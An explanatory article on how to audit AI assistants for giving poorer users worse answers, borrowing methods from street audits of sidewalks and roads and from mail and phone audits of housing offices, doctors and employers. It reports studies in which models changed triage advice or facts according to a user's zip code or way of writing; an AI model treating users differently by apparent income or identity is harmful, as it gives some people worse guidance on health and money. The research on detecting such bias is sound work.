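# Random audits of AI assistant quality by user income and neighbourhood

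## What an audit of AI assistants would have to measure

An income audit of an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, tests whether it gives poorer people worse answers than richer people. Testers send the assistant requests that appear to come from users of different incomes or neighbourhoods, raters grade the replies, and the testers compare the grades. The idea comes from street audits, in which inspectors grade randomly chosen stretches of road and sidewalk and then compare rich districts with poor ones. Many people already rely on the answers. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of adults in the United States and Britain report using such tools for financial guidance.

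In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) sent three AI systems six pairs of messages describing the same symptoms but giving different zip codes. In one pair, both messages described a two-week headache that painkillers didn't relieve, increasingly blurry vision and nausea most mornings. One gave the zip code 10021, on Manhattan's Upper East Side, where the median household income is $158,677. The other gave 10454, in the South Bronx, where it is $24,086. One of the three systems recommended the emergency room more often for the poorer zip codes.

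Suppose the assistant sends the South Bronx writer to the emergency room and tells the Upper East Side writer to book a doctor's appointment. That alone does not show that either got worse service, because the same person might get both replies by asking twice. If the difference persists over many repetitions, someone still has to decide which reply is worse. The symptoms fit raised pressure inside the skull, which needs urgent evaluation in anyone, so on medical grounds the richer writer got the worse advice. With a milder complaint, the emergency referral would be the worse advice, because it would leave the person less able to pay with a needless bill. Wong had no clinical answer key and claims only that the recommendations are inconsistent.

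### What makes a test an audit

In the social sciences, an audit study is a field experiment in which a researcher randomises one or more characteristics of individuals, sends them into the field, and tests the effect on some outcome. This is the standard definition, by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis, as quoted in *Auditing of AI* (2024). In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) observe that people in computing now apply the word "audit" to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including studies in which nobody manipulates anything. One common definition, which *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) takes from the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, covers inspecting how an algorithm works and examining its outputs for bias.

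An income audit is an experiment on an assistant's outputs. It is made up of audit probes, which are requests that a tester sends to a service in order to grade the responses. Each probe contains a cue that suggests the user's income or neighbourhood, such as a postcode, a name, a job or a way of writing. Two probes that differ only in the cue make a paired request, like the two headache messages. Three safeguards come from street audits: random selection of what to test, a fixed grading scheme, and raters who do not know which group they are grading.

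Random selection protects against hunting for examples, since a persistent user can get a bad answer out of any assistant. If testers draw requests at random from a stated pool, the average grade describes that pool. Hand-picked requests can also hide a gap between users. When Wong tried an abdominal complaint in a pilot, the assistants recommended the emergency room every time, so a tester who used only that complaint would have reported no gap.

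Randomising the cue is a separate step that guards against blaming income for some other difference between the two users. Assistants are easier to audit than landlords or employers in this respect. Researchers who send live testers to view a flat match them on traits such as age and appearance, but Vecchione and colleagues note that unobservable differences may still confound the result. A typed message doesn't reveal the tester's accent or manner, and the tester can send identical words under both postcodes.

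Researchers have to write the grading scheme before they collect the answers. A long reply about a headache can vary in length, vocabulary, warmth, caution, completeness and accuracy, and a researcher who measures everything will probably find a difference somewhere by chance. With twenty unrelated measures, each with a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that researchers choose their measures in advance, much as medical researchers do when they register a trial. Wong used a very strict scheme in which each reply had to name one of three actions (emergency room, doctor's appointment or self-care), and the main outcome was the share naming the emergency room. Because it was so narrow, this outcome did not measure whether a reply was clear or kind.

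Blind coding, in which raters don't know which group an answer belongs to, protects against the raters' own expectations. Someone who expects poor users to get curt replies will tend to find curtness. Abeliuk and colleagues anonymised the answers in their test before two machine judges, language models that grade the output of other models, scored them from 1 to 5. Answers are hard to blind, though, because their content can reveal the user's group. A reply that recommends a free clinic still points to a poor user after the postcode is deleted.

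### Models, accounts and chance

A street is one object. "ChatGPT" is several, and an auditor has to say which of them the probe reached.

An AI assistant is a product built around a model, which produces the text. The model is a large language model (LLM), trained on vast amounts of writing to continue whatever text it receives, called the prompt. The product also includes a screen, stored information, search tools and usage limits. One company may sell several models at once. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. A finding about Sol may not hold for Astra, and a finding about either model doesn't establish what a particular customer sees.

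Researchers mostly test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send prompts directly to the model. OpenAI bills this access separately from its consumer subscriptions. API tests are usually stateless, meaning that the model has no account, history or memory to draw on, which is convenient for experiments but unlike ordinary use. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people paste set questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and sent the same questions to the same models statelessly. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93 per cent of the time in the stateless tests and 35 per cent of the time in people's own accounts. The models tested, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, but assistants store more about their users today than they did then.

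Memory is the assistant's store of information about a user, which it can add to later prompts. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can include past chats, saved details, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected services such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Some adaptation to location is deliberate. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of its 2026 memory system, gives the example of a user who has mentioned living near San Francisco and should therefore get local suggestions. An assistant may therefore already have a person's neighbourhood in memory when they ask about a headache. A test without memory has to state the neighbourhood in the message itself, which few real patients would do.

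Replies also vary by chance. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can get a different reply the second time. Many APIs have a temperature setting that reduces this randomness. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely option, but replies can still differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of the remaining variation to how busy the servers are. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests. The batch size changes the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because the computer rounds as it goes, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which is sometimes enough to change the word chosen. Testers also cannot always lower the temperature.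 *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out that GPT-5 does not offer the setting.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, shows how this affects a paired request. A user asks for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes suggests one kind of project and sometimes the other, and the proportions shift with the user's name. The difference between names disappears when the request says "some" instead of "5". Because the replies vary, a single pair could show a stereotype, its reverse or no difference. An audit has to compare rates over many repetitions, which is why Wong sent the headache message 150 times per postcode to one model and 80 times to each of the others.

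### Bias about poor people and bias toward poor users

Much research on AI and class studies how a model describes or judges poor people when somebody asks about them (subject-directed bias), rather than how it treats them as users. For *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked models to supply the socioeconomic status of people they described. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave "lower-class" in 12 per cent of its answers about a Black person, 4 per cent of those about a white person and none of those about other groups. The person described takes no part in the conversation. If a bank or an employer relies on such a model, the harm falls on an applicant who may never learn of it.

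User-directed bias is a difference in how a model answers depending on who is typing. Eloundou and colleagues call its absence "first-person fairness" and argue that chatbots need it because people use them more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. This bias can affect factual answers. According to *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), models varied their answers with markers of identity in the user's language, even on questions whose answer should be the same for everyone.

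A good score on one kind of bias is no evidence about the other. A model that never marks down an applicant from a poor district might still, as Abeliuk and colleagues warn, give vaguer career advice to a user whose message signals low status. The headache pair tests for user-directed bias, as does every income audit in the sense used here.

### Where a gap could come from

Suppose a survey found that people in the South Bronx get worse answers from assistants than people on the Upper East Side. The gap could come from any of three sources, and each would need a different remedy.

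A difference in treatment means the system answers the same request differently because of who seems to be asking. Suppose two people type the same question about asking for a raise. The one whose message mentions an expensive suburb gets a target figure and a script, while the other gets encouragement and a suggestion to wait for the annual review.

Users write requests differently, which can affect the replies they get. One tenant writes "landlord wont give deposit back what do i do". Another pastes in the lease, gives the dates and asks for a letter citing the state's deadline. The second tenant will probably get the more useful reply, even if the assistant is not sensitive to income at all. Some evidence suggests that these habits vary with socioeconomic status (SES), a person's standing by income, education and occupation. *The AI Gap* (2025), a survey that collected 6,482 real prompts,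 reports that their length and concreteness differed between SES groups. It measured SES by asking people where they think they stand in society, which is a different measure from the median income of a zip code. The term "poorer users" often refers to different people in different studies.

A difference in product arises when users have different plans. If two students ask the same chemistry question late in the evening, the one on the free plan may get a weaker model because they have used up the day's allowance of the better one. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* describes a $20-a-month plan with more models and higher limits than the free service, and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500. Sources of difference can also overlap. OpenAI released its 2026 memory system to paying users in the United States first, so for a time the model received more background with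 a subscriber's short question than with the same question from a free account.

A probe that keeps the request and the product fixed and changes only the cue to the user's income or neighbourhood measures how the assistant responds to that cue. Any difference that survives repetition must come from the cue. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) makes the equivalent point about hiring. Conventional audits identify what the paper calls direct discrimination, the effect of group membership with everything else held equal, but miss disadvantages that affect the decision through the factors held equal.

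Their experiment suggests how much an ordinary audit can miss. Hiring managers rated résumés from 1 to 10. When résumés with white and Black names listed similar work experience, the gap in ratings was small and statistically insignificant. The researchers then gave another set of Black-named résumés the more limited experience that discrimination by earlier employers would have produced, and those scored about a fifth of a standard deviation below the white-named ones. An ordinary audit would have made only the first comparison and found almost no gap. Similarly, an assistant could treat every paired request alike while poorer users still got less from it because of what they ask or can afford. Choukhmane and colleagues have separated differences in treatment from differences in requests between men and women seeking investment advice, but not between rich and poor users.

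Differences in treatment are harder to separate from differences in requests when the cue is the writing itself. If an assistant gives a worse answer to a question in non-standard spelling, a tester who wrote the same question in two styles will count the gap as treatment, while a researcher surveying real prompts will attribute it to how people ask. Abeliuk and colleagues accept such pairs as long as both versions ask for the same thing. Someone has to judge whether they do, which isn't necessary when two messages differ only in a postcode.

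## What street audits found about roads and sidewalks in richer and poorer neighbourhoods

Street audits have consistently found more litter, graffiti and broken windows in poorer neighbourhoods. They have found worse sidewalks in the poorer districts of some cities and in the richer districts of others, and sometimes almost no difference by income. Public health researchers conducted most of the audits to learn whether people can comfortably walk where they live.

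### How a street audit works

To choose where to audit, researchers in the United States usually divide a city into census block groups, the smallest areas for which the census publishes demographic data. They sort the block groups by income and draw some from each band (stratification), because a random draw from the whole of a mostly middle-income city might include very few poor or rich areas. *Environmental Audits of Friendliness toward Physical Activity in Three Income Levels* (Taylor, Franzini and colleagues, 2012) covers 30 block groups, chosen at random in a large urban county in the southwestern United States to represent low-, middle- and high-income neighbourhoods.

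Within each block group, the researchers draw street segments at random. A segment usually runs from one intersection to the next. Kelly and colleagues (2007), in *The association of sidewalk walkability and physical disorder*, audited 1,780 segments in 210 block groups in Missouri, about eight per block group.

Residents' complaints can be a misleading guide to where streets are bad, though using them would be cheaper than an audit. *A community case study of pedestrian environment features of neighborhood walkability* compared audits of the streets around 12 low-income public housing developments in Boston with the number of nearby calls to 311, the city's line for reporting problems such as potholes and broken crossing signals. Each extra point on the walkability score was associated with 12 per cent more calls. Better streets drew more complaints, perhaps because more people walk on them.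 An AI company that looked for bad answers only where users complained could be misled in the same way.

Auditors then walk the segments with a checklist. Kelly and colleagues sent trained auditors in pairs to record uneven sidewalks, obstructions and "physical disorder", the field's term for litter, graffiti and other visible signs of neglect.

Researchers also have to test whether different auditors give the same street the same grade. *Reliability of 2 instruments for auditing the environment* reports on 147 street segments in St. Louis that were each audited twice. Agreement was high on most items about transport and land use, but moderate to poor on most of the eight questions about the street's general character, which leave more to the auditor's judgement.

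The percentage of segments on which two auditors agree can overstate how reliable they are. If each marks graffiti on a random 5 per cent of segments without looking, they will still agree on about 90 per cent of them, because both mostly write "none". Many researchers therefore report kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) and would be zero for these two auditors. But where streets hardly vary, chance agreement is so high that kappa can be low even though the auditors rarely disagree, a weakness that McMillan, Cubbin and colleagues (2010) mention in *Neighborhood sampling*.

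The last step is a statistical model that allows for the way segments sit inside neighbourhoods. Eight segments in one block group share much of their age, traffic and repair history, so eight uneven sidewalks there are not eight independent pieces of evidence. Kelly and colleagues used a multilevel logistic regression, which in simplified form is:

log odds that segment *i* in block group *j* is uneven = *a* + *b* × poverty in *j* + *c* × share of Black residents in *j* + *u<sub>j</sub>*

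The term *u<sub>j</sub>* stands for whatever else the segments in a block group share. The coefficient *b* measures how unevenness changes with poverty among block groups of the same racial make-up. Since poverty varies only between block groups, the precision of *b* depends more on the number of block groups (210) than on the number of segments (1,780).

### More litter in poor areas, but no rule for sidewalks

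Kelly and colleagues found no independent link between poverty and sidewalk condition, but the poorest block groups were 21 times more likely to have physical disorder. Predominantly Black block groups were 38 times more likely to have very uneven sidewalks, 15 times more likely to have heavily obstructed ones, and 12 times more likely to have physical disorder.

These multiples probably sound larger than the difference a pedestrian would notice, because logistic regression compares odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5 per cent of segments elsewhere were very uneven, 38 times the odds would mean 67 per cent of segments in mostly Black neighbourhoods, about 13 times the share. Kelly and colleagues take this still large gap as a sign that mostly Black neighbourhoods get less investment. In a segregated city many poor areas are also Black areas,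 so a comparison by income alone could have made some of the gap look like an effect of poverty. A postcode in a message to an assistant also carries information about both income and race.

In the southwestern county, Taylor and colleagues also found more disorder in low-income neighbourhoods than in middle- or high-income ones. But the low-income neighbourhoods were denser than the high-income ones and had a greater mix of homes, shops and other uses, which researchers consider good for walking because it puts destinations within walking distance.

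*Disparities in pedestrian streetscape environments by income and race/ethnicity* (Thornton, Conway and colleagues, 2016), the largest of the American walking audits, found that results depended heavily on the city. The researchers sent trained observers along 2,117 quarter-mile routes in the San Diego, Seattle and Baltimore regions. They chose block groups to get the widest spread of incomes and walkability, which makes a link with income easier to detect but means the average grade doesn't describe the region as a whole.

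In all three regions, low-income neighbourhoods had more graffiti, litter and broken windows. The results for sidewalks, crosswalks and intersections were mixed. Around San Diego, high-income and mostly White neighbourhoods had fewer and worse sidewalks, while around Seattle the low-income neighbourhoods did. Active Living Research's *Disparities in park quality and pedestrian streetscape environments* (2016), a brief on the findings, reports 19 comparisons across the three regions in which low-income or high-minority neighbourhoods were significantly worse, and 23 in which high-income or mostly White ones were. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the researchers made many comparisons, but the tally gives little support to the idea that poor areas simply get worse streets.

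An overall grade for each street could have hidden most of these differences, because poor areas' lower marks for litter would partly offset rich areas' lower marks for missing crosswalks. Thornton and colleagues conclude that findings from a single city don't generalise and recommend local audits. Similarly, an AI audit's results for one model or kind of request may not hold for another.

Parks show a similar split. *Socioeconomic and race/ethnic disparities in observed park quality* (Engelberg, Conway and colleagues, 2016) analysed 543 parks around Seattle and Baltimore. In the Seattle region, poorer neighbourhoods had better sports facilities and better amenities, such as toilets, seating and drinking fountains. The amenities score, which averaged 9.7 out of 35, was about 0.4 points lower for each additional $10,000 of median household income. Active Living Research suggests that a county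 ordinance on fairness between neighbourhoods may explain this. Around Baltimore, parks in neighbourhoods with many minority residents had better amenities where incomes were higher, but in mostly White neighbourhoods income made little difference.

In *Differences in the microenvironment for leisure physical activity and commuting*, Oliveira, Teixeira and colleagues (2026) audited streets in São Paulo. They started with the home addresses of 1,434 adults in a health survey, instead of with areas, and used Google's street-level photographs to grade 1,205 routes nearby. They compared the grades by the residents' own education. The table gives the median scores. Higher scores are better, except in the row for defects.

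| Median score | Up to 5th grade | More schooling, but high school not completed | High school | Some university or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalks | 9.2 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Sidewalk defects | 11.1 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Trees and canopy | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Aesthetics and social environment | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Overall | 35.8 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 39.2 |

The main sidewalk score, which runs from 0 to 12, barely differs by education. People who had been to university lived near sidewalks with somewhat fewer defects, and their neighbourhoods had more trees and were more attractive. The paper's abstract says that better-educated people live near better sidewalks, which matches the defects score but not the main one. Where people lived mattered more than their education. The median overall score was 43.0 in the central-western region and 34.5 in the south.

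The photographs may be out of date, a problem auditors on foot don't face. The oldest dated from January 2010 and the newest from May 2022, and Oliveira and colleagues warn that Google updates its images less often in outlying areas. The auditors might therefore have graded a sidewalk on the outskirts as it was before the city repaired it.

### How many streets an auditor has to walk

McMillan and colleagues estimate that the area within a quarter of a mile of one address can contain more than 100 street segments, which would take 17 to 34 hours to grade with the longer checklists. They tested whether grading a sample of the segments would be enough.

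Auditors working in teams of two graded every street segment within 800 metres of 11 public housing developments in Houston. The researchers then compared all the residential streets within 400 metres with random samples of 75, 50 and 25 per cent of them. They looked at whether there was a sidewalk, how attractive and how safe the street was for walking, how well it connected to other streets, and how many traffic lanes it had. Even the 25 per cent sample did not differ significantly from the full set on any of these five measures.

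Neighbouring residential streets are so alike that grading more of them adds little information. *Optimizing Scoring and Sampling Methods for Assessing Built Neighborhood Environment Quality* reports a similar pattern in low-income parts of Washington, DC, and nearby Maryland. Of the 12 street segments closest to a person's home, any three chosen at random captured nearly 90 per cent of the information about the surroundings, and any six captured 96 per cent. Auditors comparing rich and poor areas will therefore usually learn more by grading streets in another neighbourhood than by grading more in the same one. They can calculate this trade-off with sample-size formulas.

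The Houston result has limits. A quarter of a small neighbourhood's residential streets may be only a dozen segments, and a test on so few would detect only large differences. All 11 neighbourhoods surrounded public housing, so the study gives no evidence about wealthy suburbs. Main roads also vary more than residential ones. McMillan and colleagues found differences when they included main roads and compared the inner 400 metres with the ring around it. The walking safety rating, for example, differed in four of the 11 neighbourhoods.

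The saving depends on neighbouring streets being similar, as quiet streets in a Houston neighbourhood tend to be. Requests to an assistant may not be similar in this way, since an assistant that answers well about headaches may still answer badly about leases.

### Measuring roads with phones

Auditors on foot can cover a few thousand street segments at most. *Infrastructure Inequality* (Currier, Glaeser and Kreindler, 2024) covered 5.7 million by using the motion sensors in Uber drivers' phones. Most drivers keep the phone in a dashboard mount, where it records the vertical acceleration caused by bumps about five times a second. For each trip over each segment, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of these readings, which is high when the ride is bumpy.

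The raw figure depends on more than the road. A car shakes less when it goes slowly, and drivers slow down on bad roads, which makes those roads look better than they are. An old car may also shake more than a new one on the same surface. Currier and colleagues therefore fitted a model to 2.2 billion observations:

bumpiness of a trip = segment's own level + segment's own slope × speed + adjustments for driver, date and hour

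The model predicts how bumpy each segment would be at a fixed speed, 20 miles per hour for local roads. It can adjust for differences between drivers because the same driver uses many roads. If a car shakes on all of them, the model attributes the shaking to the car rather than the roads.

The roughness estimates correlate at about 0.7 with the US Department of Transportation's measure, on both highways and main roads. The official data leave out most local roads, so the researchers checked their estimates for those roads in other ways. In Chicago, local segments with a railway crossing were 1.3 standard deviations rougher than similar segments nearby, and measured roughness fell by about 18 per cent after the city resurfaced a road.

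Currier and colleagues found that roads are rougher in towns with lower median incomes, and in the poorer neighbourhoods within a town. The comparison within towns is more informative because the same authority maintains all the local roads, so smaller budgets in poor towns can't explain the gap. The link between neighbourhood income and roughness was three times as strong in less populous towns as in more populous ones.

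The study's best-known dollar figure compares neighbourhoods by race, not income. Driving on local roads costs about 15 cents a mile more, in discomfort and lost time, in a neighbourhood where all residents are Black than in one where none are. For a household that drives 3,000 miles a year on such roads, that comes to $450. The 2023 version of *Infrastructure Inequality* put the figure at $318. Within towns, the link between race and road roughness was ten times as strong in richer towns as in poorer ones.

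The researchers gave up random sampling to gain scale. They kept only segments with at least 50 recorded trips in August 2021, so the data leave out streets where few people take an Uber, even if the surface is bad.

### What observers notice besides the street

Street auditors who use a checklist are rarely blind to whether a neighbourhood is richer or poorer, because they can usually tell from the houses, the shops and the people walking past. A phone on a dashboard avoids this problem because it records only the bumps in the road.

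*Seeing Disorder* (Sampson and Raudenbush, 2004) compared what residents of about 500 block groups in Chicago said about disorder in their neighbourhood with what researchers had recorded on the same streets, and also used census data and police records. Residents reported more disorder where the researchers had recorded more, but the racial and economic make-up of the area predicted their answers more strongly than the recorded disorder did. On streets with the same level of recorded disorder, residents of every race saw more disorder if more of their neighbours were poor or belonged to minority groups.

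Those residents were giving a general opinion. A trained auditor who ticks boxes for specific items has less room for such impressions, though how much less is unclear. In the St. Louis reliability test, the auditors recorded physical disorder on 67 lower-income segments and on none of the higher-income ones. They probably didn't imagine a gap of that size, but they could all see the neighbourhood, so the test can't show whether their expectations widened it. The most consistent finding of the walking audits, that poor areas have more disorder, is also the one most exposed to this bias. Expectations are less likely to affect whether an auditor records that a sidewalk exists.

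Auditors also differ in how strictly they grade, and a neighbourhood graded mostly by a strict observer will look worse than it is. Hoeben, Steenbeek and Pauwels (2018), in *Measuring Disorder*, studied observations from 1,422 street segments in 253 neighbourhoods in and around The Hague. They found that researchers who leave observer differences out of their model overestimate the differences between neighbourhoods. Adding a term for the observer beside the term for the neighbourhood corrects this, but only if each observer covers several neighbourhoods.

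Researchers can also assign locations to raters at random, so that no area's scores depend on one person's standards. *Spatial predictive properties of built environment characteristics*, an audit from online street images, did this with 11 trained raters across the whole study region. Random assignment doesn't correct for expectations that all the raters share, however. If they all expect litter in poor districts, the average scores will still be biased.

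### Why the method works for streets

The researchers in St. Louis could have the same 147 street segments graded again and attribute most of the disagreement to the auditors, because the sidewalks had hardly changed between visits. An AI assistant may answer the same request differently the second time, so a tester who wants two raters to grade the same reply has to save its text.

Auditors can also sample from a nearly complete list, since every public street is on a map. Lists of other things are less reliable. Engelberg and colleagues compiled 2,879 parks from local government records, websites and commercial maps, and selected 720 to audit, but their raters could grade only 550. The rest were private or inaccessible, or the raters could not find them. Auditors can discover such errors by visiting the sites. There is no public list of what people in the South Bronx ask ChatGPT, and an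 outside tester who invents a set of questions has no equivalent way to check it.

People mostly agree on what makes a good street. A cracked sidewalk is worse than a level one for almost everybody, in rich and poor districts alike. Engelberg and colleagues could write a rule that a basketball court without nets or painted lines counts as a court but scores lower for quality, and few park users would object.

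Even for roads, people do not fully agree on what counts as good quality. The phones in Currier and colleagues' study registered speed bumps and brick paving as roughness, although residents may have wanted both. The researchers expect roughness that residents chose to be more common in wealthy areas. If so, the gap in unwanted roughness between rich and poor areas is larger than the gap they measured. They also found fewer fatal crashes in towns with rougher roads, possibly because people drive more slowly there, so a driver and a parent of small children could reasonably grade the same street differently. Such disagreements are more common with an assistant's answers, because a short, plain reply may suit one user and be too little for another.

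## Test letters, calls and web searches sent from different addresses

Auditors can grade a housing office or an employer, like an AI assistant, only after someone asks it for something. In a correspondence audit, researchers write to many offices as invented people, using the same text each time and choosing at random which name or address goes on each letter. They then compare how often, how quickly and how helpfully the offices reply. In a telephone audit, trained callers follow a script instead.

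Some researchers send one message to each office and compare the averages. Others send several applications to the same employer, like paired requests in an AI audit. The second design can detect a smaller gap with the same number of messages, because an employer who replies to everybody adds nothing to the difference between applicants. But the recipient may notice two similar letters, and if the researchers space them out, the job may be filled before the second arrives. A model in a stateless test can't notice the similarity because it has no record of the first request.

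### Emails to public offices

Einstein and Glick (2015), in *Does Race Affect Access to Government Services?*, sent one short email to each of 1,017 public housing authorities in the United States, asking how to apply for housing and how long the waiting list was. The sender had one of six names, two suggesting a white person, two a Black person and two a Hispanic person. The test varied race but not income, since every sender claimed to be eligible for public housing.

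The authorities answered 60.7 per cent of the emails from Black names and 57.5 per cent of those from white names. The rate for Hispanic names was about five points below the white rate. Neither difference from the white rate was statistically significant. The clearest gap was in tone, with 61 per cent of replies to white names greeting the sender by name, against 41 per cent of replies to Hispanic names.

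Einstein and Glick measured friendliness by the greeting because it leaves little to the coder's judgement. Blind coding would have been difficult, since a coder checking for "Dear Ms. Martinez" has to read the name. They also checked whether the reply answered the question about the waiting list. Only 48 per cent did, with no significant difference between groups.

The gap in greetings has not been replicated. In 2020 another team sent the same email to a larger set of agencies and analysed 2,099 of them, about three times as many as had received an email from a white or Hispanic name in the first test. The difference in friendly replies was under one percentage point, compared with 13 points when the team analysed the original data in the same way, counting silence as unfriendly. FORRT's *Does Race Affect Access to Government Services?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2025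 replication as failed. The 2020 team also changed the names, from Santiago and Gabriela Martinez to Joe Garcia and Michael Hernandez, to make the senders seem more likely to be American-born. The original gap may have depended on the names, or housing officials may have changed how they reply to emails since the first test.

Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, emailed 19,079 school districts, libraries, sheriffs' offices and other local services. Some emails asked for opening hours, and others asked something slightly harder, such as which documents a parent needs to enrol a child. The offices answered 71.7 per cent of emails from two white-sounding names and 68.0 per cent of those from two Black-sounding names. Einstein and Glick's test was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. With about 340 emails per group, chance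 alone would typically shift the difference between two groups by nearly four points, compared with less than one point with about 9,500 per group.

The average also hid differences between services. The gap was about seven points at sheriffs' offices, while job centres showed no significant gap.

Giulietti and colleagues measured the quality of the replies without human graders. A computer counted the words and the hours of delay, and neither differed by race. The researchers classed a reply as cordial if it used the sender's name or contained a word such as "Hi", "Dear" or "Thank". By this test, 73.5 per cent of replies to white names were cordial, compared with 67.9 per cent of replies to Black names. Expectations about the sender can't affect a keyword search, so it doesn't need blinding. But it would count "Hi, we can't help you" as cordial and miss a warm, detailed answer that began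 without a greeting.

### Callers on welfare and applicants from poor districts

Tests of class are rarer than tests of race. In 2011 two researchers posing as new patients telephoned 375 family doctors' offices in Toronto, once each. They randomly varied whether the caller claimed to be a bank employee who had just been transferred to the city or a person on welfare, and whether the caller mentioned diabetes and back pain. The offices offered an appointment to 22.6 per cent of the supposed bank employees and 14.3 per cent of the supposed welfare recipients. The figures were 37.1 and 23.8 per cent when offers of a screening visit or a place on a waiting list were included.

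Ontario's public insurance pays doctors the same for a rich patient as for a poor one, so the usual financial explanation doesn't apply. The offices also didn't seem to be avoiding patients who would need more time, since they offered appointments more often to callers with chronic illnesses (23.5 per cent) than to healthy ones (12.8 per cent).

The size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers had planned for 540 calls, and the smaller number left a wide margin of error. The odds of an appointment for the bank employee were somewhere between 1.02 and 3.08 times those for the welfare recipient. The callers also knew which part they were playing, and although they had trained to keep a neutral tone, a slight difference in voice could have affected the result.

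CNW's *Response to CMAJ Study Regarding Patient Access* (2013), a press release on behalf of Ontario's doctors, states that doctors never ask about socioeconomic status when deciding whether to see a patient. In the test, the caller mentioned socioeconomic status, so doctors did not need to ask.

The French economists Bunel, L'Horty and Petit (2014) tested the effect of neighbourhood directly in *Discrimination based on place of residence and access to employment*. They answered 498 advertisements for waiters and cooks in the Paris region, sending six applications to each, 2,988 in all, from young men with common French names and equivalent training and experience. Three applicants lived in the 18th district of Paris, within two kilometres of one another, and three in Seine-Saint-Denis, a poorer *département* (a large administrative area) nearby. The researchers varied the CVs' layout, hobbies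 and past employers because identical CVs would have given the test away. They rotated the identities among the CVs so that no address always had the most attractive one.

A positive reply was an invitation to an interview or a request for more information. The table shows the results for the best-off and the most deprived address in each area.

| Applicant's address | Median household income there | Positive replies |
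|---|---|---|
| Place du Tertre, Paris | €25,400 | 26.5% |
| Deprived part of the 18th district, Paris | €13,700 | 21.3% |
| Le Raincy, Seine-Saint-Denis | €26,630 | 17.5% |
| Deprived part of Bondy, Seine-Saint-Denis | €13,200 | 17.1% |

Within Paris, the poor address lowered an applicant's chances by about five points, but within Seine-Saint-Denis it made no significant difference. The applicant from Le Raincy, the richest of the four places, did worse than the one from the deprived part of Paris. Employers seem to have reacted more to the reputation of the whole *département* than to the income of the neighbourhood, although Le Raincy is also further from most of the restaurants. An assistant might likewise react to the name of a city but have little information about each postcode, in which case comparing two postcodes in one city would show no gap.

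Bunel and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap to check whether the gap between the first and last rows could be due to chance. They drew 498 job offers at random from the 498 in their study, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap. They did this 10,000 times. The gap was 9.4 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 6.3 to 12.5. They drew whole job offers rather than single applications because replies from the same restaurant are related.

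*Discrimination based on place of residence and access to employment* (2015), the journal version, states that a good address "can triple" the chances of an interview. The higher average rate in the table, 26.5 per cent, is only about one and a half times the lower, 17.1 per cent, so a threefold difference could only hold for particular groups of applicants.

Other tests of addresses have found smaller effects or none. Bunel and colleagues review two such tests. In one, with 140 vacancies for accountants around Paris, the reputation of the applicant's town made no significant difference. In the other, with 117 vacancies for waiters, it made a difference of 4.5 points. In a British test across three local labour markets, applicants from neighbourhoods with a poor reputation were 2.6 points less likely to get an interview, but the difference was not statistically significant.

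### What else a name or an address signals

The standing objection to all these tests is that recipients infer several things at once from a name or an address. An employer may reject an applicant from Seine-Saint-Denis because of the commute. A librarian may ignore a message from Tyrone Washington because the name suggests that the sender is poor or young. The same objection applies to a postcode in a message to a language model.

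Bunel and colleagues could test whether journey time explained the penalty, because they knew where each restaurant was. Where the Parisian applicants had the shorter journey by at least five minutes, applicants from Seine-Saint-Denis were 10.4 points less likely to get a positive reply. Where the journeys were about equal, the gap was 5.4 points. Where the Parisians had the longer journey, there was no significant gap, although an employer who cared only about punctuality should have preferred the applicants from Seine-Saint-Denis. Journey time therefore accounts for part of the penalty but probably not all of it. The equal-journey comparison is the fairest of the three, but it rests on only 54 job offers.

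An address can also make an applicant cheaper to hire. Chareyron, L'Horty and Petit (2023), in *Discrimination in Access to Employment*, contacted 3,000 recruiters around Lille in October 2021 and found that living in a deprived neighbourhood helped applicants of French origin but not those of North African origin. The likely reason for this advantage is Emplois francs, a government scheme that pays employers for hiring jobseekers from such neighbourhoods, so the effect of an address can change with policy. Challe, Chareyron and colleagues (2020), in *The failure of the "Emplois Francs" scheme*, evaluated an earlier stage of the scheme with three waves of tests six months apart and found only a small decrease in discrimination by address.

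Names raise a similar problem. Einstein and Glick tried to choose names that suggested people of the same age. They criticise an earlier test for comparing DeShawn with Jake. Hardly anyone was called DeShawn before 1970, while Jake has been used for over a century, so the test may have measured a reaction specifically to young Black men. Giulietti and colleagues used both DeShawn and Jake. They also found that Tyrone Washington got fewer replies than DeShawn Jackson (66.9 against 69.1 per cent). The surname may be one reason, since about 90 per cent of Americans called Washington are Black, compared with 53 per cent of those called Jackson. The size of a gap depends partly on how strongly the chosen cue suggests the group.

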